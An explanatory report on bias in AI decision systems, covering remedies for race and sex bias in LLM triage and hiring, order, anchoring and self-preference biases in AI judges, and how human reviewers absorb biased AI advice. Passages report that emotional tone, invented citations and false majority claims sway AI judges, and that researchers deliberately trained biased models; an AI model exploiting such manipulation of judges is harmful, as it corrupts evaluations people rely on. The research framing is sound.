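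### Which remedies worked

The most dependable way to prevent bias from a stated race or sex is to remove it before any model reads the case. When Wang and colleagues removed the patient's race from the text given to every agent, the gap between versions of a case that differed only in race necessarily disappeared, because the versions became identical. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five model families. Masking race only at the final step failed for the same models.

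In *EQUITRIAGE*, removing patients' names, ages and sex had little effect on Gemini's agreement with hospital staff, which fell from 0.598 to 0.584 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek's fell from 0.535 to 0.446, and Nemotron's from 0.436 to 0.208. Age is medically useful, so some of that loss may come from removing age rather than sex.

These tests make the remedy look more effective than it is, however, because the two people's records are otherwise identical. Real records contain other clues to a patient's sex, and some diagnoses depend on it.

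Telling a model to ignore demographics is easier but much less reliable. *EQUITRIAGE* included a prompt that did this and another that asked for step-by-step reasoning. These are the extra women rated less urgent per 1,000 pairs, calculated as before, with a minus sign again meaning more men:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore demographics | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
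| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 | 41 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 5 | −42 | −35 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −5 | 8 | 9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | −18 | −10 | −34 |

The fairness instruction reduced Gemini's bias without making the model less accurate, but had almost no effect on DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 Nano had no clear bias before the instruction, but afterward it disadvantaged men almost as much as DeepSeek had disadvantaged women.

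Prompting DeepSeek to reason step by step roughly doubled its bias. Gemini's measured bias was zero with this prompt, but that was not a success because it gave 93% of patients the most urgent rating. All five models agreed less with hospital staff when told to reason. Young and Matthews think that listing each risk factor led the models to treat every one as a reason to rate the patient as more urgent.

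In other tasks, reasoning did not cause this harm. Huang and colleagues found that turning up the models' built-in reasoning partly offset the effect of stigmatising notes. The radiology study found no significant differences when the models reasoned step by step, but there may have been no real bias to remove. The studies used different models and different kinds of reasoning, so a hospital would have to test the combination it plans to use.

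Models are poor at correcting their own bias. Wang and colleagues told every agent to recognise and correct its own bias, which widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Huang and colleagues gave models definitions of stigmatising language and had them rewrite the notes neutrally before deciding. This helped less than extra reasoning did, perhaps because the models missed some of the language that was influencing them.

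If race or sex has to stay in the record, a developer can run each case once for every group and average the results. This also removes the gap by construction, and Wang and colleagues found that it kept accuracy about the same, though it requires several runs per patient. They prefer a team of agents in which each is told the patient is a different race. When all the agents could read each other's answers, the gap between those told the patient was Black and those told the patient was White was 67% to 94% smaller than in an ordinary team. When the agents worked in a chain, each reading only the previous one's answer, the gap remained or grew.

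Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal calculations instead. As an LLM reads a résumé, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared activations for different groups to find the direction in which they differed, then edited each activation x:

x′ = x − (x · v)v + cv

Here v is the direction, with a length of 1, x · v is the activation's position along it, and c is a fixed value between the groups. Suppose résumés from men average 1 along this direction and those from women average 3. Setting c to 2 would move every résumé to 2, which would remove that signal of the applicant's sex and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

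The edit usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%, with little loss of ability. It worked in the realistic hiring prompts where instructions had failed, even though the researchers had found the directions using simple artificial examples. They applied it to open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. An employer that rents a model such as GPT-4o has no access to the activations, so it would depend on the provider to make the edit.

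## Order, anchoring, self-preference and political slant in AI judgements

A system can treat every patient or applicant alike and still be biased. It may favour whichever option comes first, or give too much weight to a friend's reassuring remark. A swap test that changes only the person won't reveal such a bias, because both versions of the case list the options in the same order and include the same remark.

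### The order of the options

An auditor can test for order bias by asking the same question twice with the options in a different order each time. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did this with four ordinary LLMs and eight fast decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The first decision model, Jev, appeared in September 2026, and businesses already use it to score job candidates.

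One of the 58,492 questions was whether the poor or the rich people in a neighbourhood use drugs. The correct answer was that you couldn't tell from the text. A model called Laya chose option A with a probability of 83% when that option was poor people and 84% when it was rich people.

This is how often some of the models changed their answer when two options swapped places, with the range across 11 subjects such as age and religion:

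| Model | Type | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Von | Decision model | 0.0% |
| Jev | Decision model | 0.1–2.1% |
| Clef | Decision model | 5.4–9.5% |
| Laya | Decision model | 22–33% |
| Tev1-0.8B | Decision model | 41–60% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Ordinary LLM | 40–67% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Ordinary LLM | 38–73% |

Rerunning the questions changed far fewer decisions, about 0.5%. Von's developers built it so that the order of the options can't affect its choice, which shows that the problem is avoidable.

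Developers also use LLMs as judges, which read two answers to a question and pick the better one. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted how many verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, beyond those that changed when the same prompt was repeated. Two LLMs from 2024 changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100. Five LLMs from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed at most 6. All eight decision models in the study had a clear order bias, of up to 24 verdicts in 100.

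Some other recent LLMs still have a strong order bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of the texts affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose whichever text came second. The size of the bias can also differ between models from the same developer. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were within 0.2 percentage points of an even split between first and second place, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 12.5 points away.

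How an auditor reads the verdict also affects how much order bias they find. A common shortcut takes the verdict from the first word or symbol the model would produce, without letting it write an answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which a judge did not begin with a verdict. With the shortcut, 89.7% of the verdicts appeared to depend on order, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished its answer.

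The order in which an AI system reads information can affect its decisions about people's rights. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had LLMs decide legal cases, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Eight models had a significant order bias. In hiring, a tool that always lists applicants alphabetically could give the same surnames an advantage.

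### Yes-or-no questions and the preference for inaction

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also asked models whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. In both orders, Qwen3.5-9B answered yes to almost every pair and Qwen3.5-0.8B answered no. Averaging the two orders gives each model a score of about 0.5, which looks neutral, but the answers can't be used to tell which sentence is more stereotypical.

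Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a related problem in moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, they gave LLMs and people the same dilemmas and varied the wording of the question. Most of the LLMs were biased towards answering "no", but people were not. Such a model could answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet?"

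The LLMs also had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing, even when acting would do more good overall. In people, this bias can lead parents to refuse a vaccine that is much safer than the disease. Cheung and colleagues tested models that are now about two years old, so both biases may be stronger or weaker in current models.

### Friends' remarks and ChatGPT Health

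OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the launch on 60 cases written by doctors. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of transport, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. The service chose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

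The comments were either falsely reassuring, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or falsely alarming. Ramaswamy and colleagues call their influence anchoring and report an odds ratio of 11.7, which applies only to the 30 borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a comment (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 without one (3.3%).

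The odds ratio calculated directly from those counts is (32 ÷ 208) ÷ (8 ÷ 232), or about 4.5. The 11.7 comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between cases, and its margin of error is 3.7 to 36.6. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a comment stayed within the acceptable range. In clear-cut cases, comments had no significant effect on how often the service underrated the urgency. The study is weak evidence that comments usually delay care, though it is good evidence that a comment can change borderline advice.

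Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to show that the service treats people equally. The service underrated urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The true difference could be anywhere from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them.

Adding normal laboratory results, a medically irrelevant detail, had a much larger effect in one case. When a patient described suicidal thoughts, the service displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions without the results, but in none of the 16 with them.

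ChatGPT Health also tended to choose the middle levels of urgency. It underrated the urgency in 52% of its responses to emergencies and overrated it in 65% of its responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home. The emergency figure is based on two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service.

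*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the original cases. The models underrated 17% of the emergencies in the original format, and 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as patients might and let the models answer freely. When the models had to answer the same reworded messages with a single letter, the figure fell to 21%. Many of the free answers told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned, but the researchers scored this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health's real error rate is therefore uncertain, and a test of anchoring could also give different results in an ordinary conversation.

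Claims about what most people prefer can influence AI judges in a similar way. Lukassen and colleagues told judges that most people preferred the worse of two answers. Beyond the changes expected by chance, this changed 6 in 100 verdicts by the LLM Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 in 100 by two decision models built from it. A buyer of such a decision model therefore can't rely on tests of the original LLM.

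### A preference for machine-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs favour text written by LLMs. They had five models write alternatives to human-written descriptions of products, research papers and films, then asked the same models to choose between the two versions. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

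Each pair appeared in both orders, but order bias can still hide a preference. An early version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content. In the other 20% of cases, it picks the machine-written text nine times out of ten. Overall, it would pick the machine-written text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

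Machine-written text may sometimes be better. In the early version, people also chose GPT-4's summaries of research papers more often than the originals. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) doubted that the models were recognising AI authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) noted in reply that experts had typically written the human product descriptions and paper summaries, so the AI text was not being compared with careless writing.

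Researchers often call this self-preference, but the models did not clearly favour their own text over other models'. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results and found that models chose their own product descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' 77.5%. Across products, papers and films, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The study could probably have detected a difference of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the analysis uses public data that others can check.

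Results from other tasks are mixed. Żatuchin cites Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), who compared 20 judges on answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answer and nine favoured the other answer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) excluded judges' own answers and found that judges still favoured models from the same family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Some apparent self-preference is justified, because a strong model's own answer is often correct.

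An employer that ranks cover letters with an LLM could favour applicants who used an LLM over equally good applicants who wrote their own. Laurito and colleagues warn that the cost of access to a good model could become a kind of tax on taking part in the market.

### Tone, citations and typing errors

An emotional tone misled AI judges more than the order of the answers did. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and had a similar effect on the 2026 LLMs. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

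Adding an invented citation to the better answer cut the typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 41%, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 81%. The models apparently distrusted the citations, which may have been sensible because some were implausible. But accuracy rose only because the citation was on the worse answer.

Errors like these can distort measurements of bias. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, asked four LLMs whether passages took a side on a question that invited a stereotype, then added typing errors and informal spelling to the passages. At realistic levels, these changes altered 0.7% to 12.3% of verdicts, depending on the model and the kind of error. Most of the altered verdicts went from neutral to biased. An auditor who used an LLM to check chat messages for prejudice could therefore overestimate it among people who type carelessly.

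### Political slant

Political slant is a consistent tilt towards one side of a political dispute. Many outside researchers have measured it by asking models to agree or disagree with political statements, but a model that tends to agree will seem to hold whatever views the statements express. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, also found that models gave different answers when they didn't have to choose from a list.

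Another approach is to ask the public. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of 24 models' answers to political questions. On most questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

Developers test for political slant with something closer to a swap test. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes giving a model paired requests from opposing sides, such as requests for essays in favour of each US party's health policy, and checking whether the two answers are equally helpful. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes using about 500 questions, worded in ways that range from neutral to strongly partisan. Both companies use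 LLMs to grade the answers, so a grader's own biases can affect the result.

These methods apply different standards of neutrality. Two equally persuasive essays for and against the safety of a vaccine would pass a test of equal treatment, but one would mislead its readers. An answer that follows the evidence may seem slanted to people who reject that evidence.

Moral questions may have no agreed answer to compare an AI's judgement with. Mozo Quesada and colleagues used 3,000 everyday dilemmas that richer and poorer people had judged, and the two groups disagreed on 41.7% of them. In one, a farm worker who can't afford water takes it illegally from a public well. The poorer group called this wrong and the richer group called it justified, so any clear verdict agrees with only one group. An organisation that wants a neutral model, as US federal procurement rules now require, has to define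 "neutral".

### Why the resemblance to human bias can mislead

People also favour options because of their position, defer to majorities and prefer inaction. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* describes LLMs as mirroring human tendencies in their behaviour without having true cognition. Some of these patterns may come from human writing in the models' training data, but models and people can behave alike for different reasons.

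Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the omission and "no" biases. Order bias can depend on details of the software. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues swapped the letters A and B but left the answers in place, Clef changed 7.5% of its choices, nearly as many as when they moved the answers.

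Remedies designed for people may therefore fail. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, but the decision models' bias remained. Turning on a model's reasoning can even make it less consistent. Qwen3.5-9B changed 18% to 27% of its judgements after the answers were swapped with reasoning off, and 40% to 67% with reasoning on.

### What the remedies leave untouched

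Randomising the order stops a tool from favouring the same applicant or supplier every time, but an individual can still lose because of an unlucky position. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes order bias from each decision. Lukassen and colleagues found that doing this with the decision models doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. It doesn't correct for bias related to tone or a preference for machine-written text, because those features stay with the answer wherever it appears.

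Reversing a yes-or-no question shows whether a model gives the same reply either way. If it does, the user knows that the advice is unreliable but still has no answer.

A judge from a different developer avoids any preference for its own or related models' text. It won't remove a preference that the judges share, and all five models in the Laurito study favoured GPT-4's product descriptions. Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models and the 2026 LLMs tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, so agreement between several judges may only mean that they made the same mistake. Rewriting both texts in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half in a study by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Żatuchin.

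An organisation can also send decisions to a person when the model is uncertain. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 60% changed, compared with 3% of those above 90%. But adding an emotional tone or a citation to the better answer often changed confident verdicts too. For health advice, a developer could remove a friend's opinion before the model reads the case, but friends and relatives sometimes notice symptoms that the patient has missed.

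## What people do with a biased recommendation

The usual safeguard against a biased system is to have a person check its recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review in 2024. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that a second AI reviewer left significant bias in some categories, and concludes that clinicians must remain the "ultimate safeguard". But a human reviewer can offset a bias only if they notice that the advice is wrong and decide differently. To test whether people do this, researchers have given them deliberately biased advice.

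### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

Acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels, has several common causes that need different treatment. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians read short case descriptions with chest X-rays. Each assessed two patients without AI help, and 73.0% of these diagnoses were right.

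For six other patients, the clinicians also saw a model's predictions. Three sets came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had biased on purpose. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

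| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, so they should have exposed the biased models. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant this to be obvious and were surprised when it didn't help. The difference of about 2 points between the last two rows could be due to chance. The data are compatible with a benefit of up to 7 points, but even that would not have made up for the whole loss.

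A hospital could miss this harm if it looked only at overall accuracy. Suppose a model misleads clinicians about one patient in ten and helps them with the rest, changing their accuracy by the amounts in the table for advice without heatmaps. Overall accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points (0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3), but accuracy for the affected patients would fall by 11.3 points.

Jabbour and colleagues used an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients. Experience also reduces the effect of wrong suggestions but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists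 and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, which would be a high error rate for a real tool.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that LLM suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but that the benefit was much smaller when the suggestions were biased.

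### Describing a risk or prescribing an action

The wording of biased advice can change how much harm it does. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency, and decided in each case whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the men's race and religion at random.

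Some participants received no AI advice. Others saw advice from a version of GPT-2, an early LLM, which the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men. They needed only 2,000 short example sentences to create this bias. The advice was either an instruction to call for police or medical help, or a flag that appeared when the model detected a risk of violence.

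These are the odds ratios for calling the police, where a figure above 1 means that participants did so more often for African American men than for White men, or for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention:

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
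| Non-experts, African American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the biased instructions produced statistically significant differences. If clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African American men in the same situation.

The flags may have done less harm partly because people ignored them. Non-experts made nearly the same decisions whether the flags came from the biased model or an unbiased one, and flags that people ignore can't improve decisions either. The clinicians' results are more encouraging, because they tended to follow the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. A model with the same bias but fewer flags might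 have been more persuasive.

The results for flags are also imprecise. For clinicians' decisions about African American men, the data are compatible with an odds ratio as high as 1.65, so they don't rule out that the flags were as harmful as the instructions.

### How closely reviewers follow a biased shortlist

Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the US to choose candidates for interviews. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two of the four qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any shortlist that included him. Every remaining shortlist therefore had either one or two White candidates.

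The AI's moderate bias was based on how three real LLMs had ranked similar résumés, or on the mirror image of their preferences. In the severe version, it recommended both candidates from one side and neither from the other. These are the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager:

| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that a reviewer picked two White candidates |
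|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Recommend only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Recommend only other candidates | 0% | 9% |

The 90% figure is the share of shortlists with two White candidates, not the share of interviews that went to White candidates. At that rate, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others has a 55% chance. Without bias, everyone's chance would be 75%.

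The participants were online volunteers rather than professional recruiters. The researchers had also matched the qualified candidates closely, so reviewers who followed the AI gave up little in candidate quality. People might resist more if the AI passed over someone clearly better. But many real shortlisting decisions are between similar applicants, where a small influence from the AI can decide who gets an interview.

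Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status. This seemed to make them about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes, although none of the direct comparisons was significant. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) says such tests might be useful in hiring training, but Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, did not want to place all the responsibility on users. The researchers argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that policies requiring a human in the loop don't solve the problem.

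### Bias that remains after the tool is gone

Staff may keep making a biased tool's mistakes after their organisation withdraws it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people diagnose a fictitious disease from images of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest the rule was reversed. A supposed AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

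In one experiment, people using an AI misclassified 35% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the researchers removed the AI, its former users still misclassified 18% of these samples, compared with 5% for those who had worked alone. The former users also tended to extend the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

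In another experiment, everyone worked both with and without the AI, in one order or the other. These are the error rates on the samples that the AI got wrong:

| Order | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

People who first practised alone, and classified 93% of these samples correctly, did no better with the AI than those who had used it from the start. Across both groups, 80.7% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. The unaided phase came straight after the assisted one, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts for days or months.

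*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a warning would help. While using the AI, people misclassified 13% of the critical samples if they had been told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, compared with 29% if they had been told nothing about its accuracy. A general warning about errors and bias also reduced how much bias people picked up, but people who used the AI with a warning still made more errors than people who never used it.

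The uninformed participants in the first of these experiments estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they made the most mistakes. A reviewer can know roughly how often a system is wrong without knowing which recommendation to reject.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether 105 practising physicians would correct an AI system once they saw what happened to the patients. The AI labelled 30 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned the outcome.

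The physicians treated 89% of the patients the AI labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 patients in the first group and about 14 of the rest would recover, so the AI would appear to be right. The physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. To discover the error, they would have had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise that either.

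### Feedback loops between people and models

Bias can also grow as it passes from people to a model and back. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image model trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

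The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If a model can't learn which groups of faces people call sad, its best strategy is to give the more common answer every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the model on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". The model then called every group sad. When they added the same 3% bias to otherwise accurate labels, the model's bias stayed at 3%.

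New participants then judged each group of faces, saw the biased model's answer and had the chance to change their own. The first answers they gave, before seeing the model's, also shifted, from calling 51% of groups sad in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. When people replaced the model, the bias did not grow. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the model disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did.

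People can also learn to make better judgments from an algorithm. In a task about the direction of moving dots, practice with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the two effects were equally large.

The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men made up 85% of its pictures of financial managers, and after seeing some of these pictures, people were more likely to pick a White man as the probable financial manager. Seeing abstract patterns instead had no such effect.

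Glickman and Sharot did not test a complete feedback loop, because they did not train a second model on the answers of people the first had influenced. An organisation could complete the loop by using its reviewers' decisions as labels to train the next version of their tool.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of LLMs. The correlation between them fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT's release to −0.28 after it, though it should have risen if people were absorbing the models' biases. The high earlier correlation suggests that the models had learned existing human biases. The later fall may only reflect a change in the questions, but it doesn't support the idea that forecasters have been copying LLMs.

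### When reviewers help and when they add bias

Human review can work well when a mistake is visible in a single case. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical LLM. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, such as an invented finding on a heart scan, in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught them, and the combination made fewer errors overall. A doctor can catch an invented finding by checking the patient's record, but a bias rarely shows in a single case.

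Directing reviewers' attention to doubtful cases may also help them do better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained serious planted errors for three of the cases. Some physicians also learned the model's usual accuracy and saw a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other LLMs. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's. However, the signal might still be green for a biased recommendation if the other models had the same bias.

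Reviewers who reject some of a system's advice can still leave its bias in place or create a new one. Suppose a triage tool wrongly rates 50 seriously ill men and 50 seriously ill women as not urgent. Nurses correct the rating for 30 of the men but only 10 of the women, perhaps because they take men's chest pain more seriously. After the review, 20 men and 40 women still have the wrong rating.

In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found signs that reviewers resisted some biased recommendations more than others. Reviewers who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant shifted their choices by only 4 percentage points on average when a severely biased AI followed racial stereotypes about jobs, but by 49 points when it went against those stereotypes. Their own account of how much the AI mattered was therefore a poor guide to what they did. They may have been wary of an AI that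 repeated a familiar prejudice but not of one that reversed it.

Human review may also achieve little. Doctors could choose which borderline patients to enrol in the care-management programme that used predicted costs, but they enrolled only slightly more Black patients than random selection would have.

### What reviewers need

Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the system's, and they can still use good advice afterwards. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) had 50 US physicians answer questions about a patient with chest pain, then reconsider after reading advice from GPT-4. Only 12% initially got the first question right, which was on triage, and many of the improvements after the advice came on that question, according to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized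 controlled trial*.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice is not enough to prevent bias, because Glickman and Sharot's participants did so every time and still became biased. An organisation could therefore give reviewers some cases without AI advice and compare their answers with known outcomes. If the reviewers' errors begin to resemble the system's, they are probably learning its bias.

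Reviewers also need time to read each application if they are to assess applicants properly. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute per qualified résumé to imitate real recruitment, where hurried people may fall back on biased shortcuts. They did not test whether a longer limit would have helped. Even at one minute each, 500 applications would take more than eight hours, so an employer has to plan for that work or give each reviewer fewer applications.

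Extra time is more useful if the reviewer has information that the system lacks. In the hotline and résumé experiments, participants had little information beyond the text that the AI had supposedly assessed. A triage nurse can examine the patient, and a recruiter can speak to the applicant. Reviewers should also see the system's error rates for each group.

Finally, the organisation should record the reviewer's first judgement, the system's recommendation, the final decision and, where possible, the outcome. Comparing these records by group would reveal the nurses' uneven corrections, which an audit of the triage tool alone would miss. A low rate of overrides could mean that the system is usually right or that reviewers approve everything. To find out which, the organisation could occasionally include an old case with a recommendation it knows is wrong and check whether reviewers override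 it.

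## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or withdraw a biased system

Almost every system will turn out to have some bias, and so will the people it would assist or replace. An organisation is more likely to make a sound decision, and to be able to explain it later, if it takes these steps in order:

1. Name the use and the action that will follow from the output.
2. Choose what to compare the system with, usually current practice.
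3. Measure its errors on local people, separately for each group.
4. Weigh the errors by the harm they do.
5. Choose an option, such as using the system, restricting it, changing it or waiting.
6. Set the conditions for stopping.

The first step is to name the action the system will be used for, because the same error can be trivial in one use and serious in another. A false match in a photo album mislabels a holiday picture, but in a police search it can put an innocent person under suspicion. The use also determines what to test. If a hospital plans to have a team of language models rate patients' urgency, it has to test the whole team, because Wang, Wang and Yang found that a fairness instruction at the last step did not remove bias from earlier steps.

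The organisation should choose the comparison and the stopping conditions before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the ones that support what it already wants to do.

### Comparing the system with current practice

A tool that misses 20% of heart attacks in women may still be an improvement if doctors miss 30%. Such comparisons are difficult to make fairly when the decision itself determines which outcomes are observed, a problem called selective labels. In bail decisions, for example, data on whether defendants return to court exist only for those who were released.

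Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a way round this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. They trained a model to predict which defendants would miss their court date, then asked whether it would have chosen better than the judges. They used the fact that some judges release more people than others, and that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

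Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can take the 90 released by the lenient judges, use the model to pick the 10 riskiest to detain, and count how many of the remaining 80 missed their court date. They know the outcome for all 90 because all were released. They can fairly compare this count with the count for the 80 released by the strict judges, who saw similar defendants.

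In a citywide simulation, the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. It could have achieved nearly the same gains without raising the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed. The main outcome, labeled "crime" in the study, was mostly failure to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

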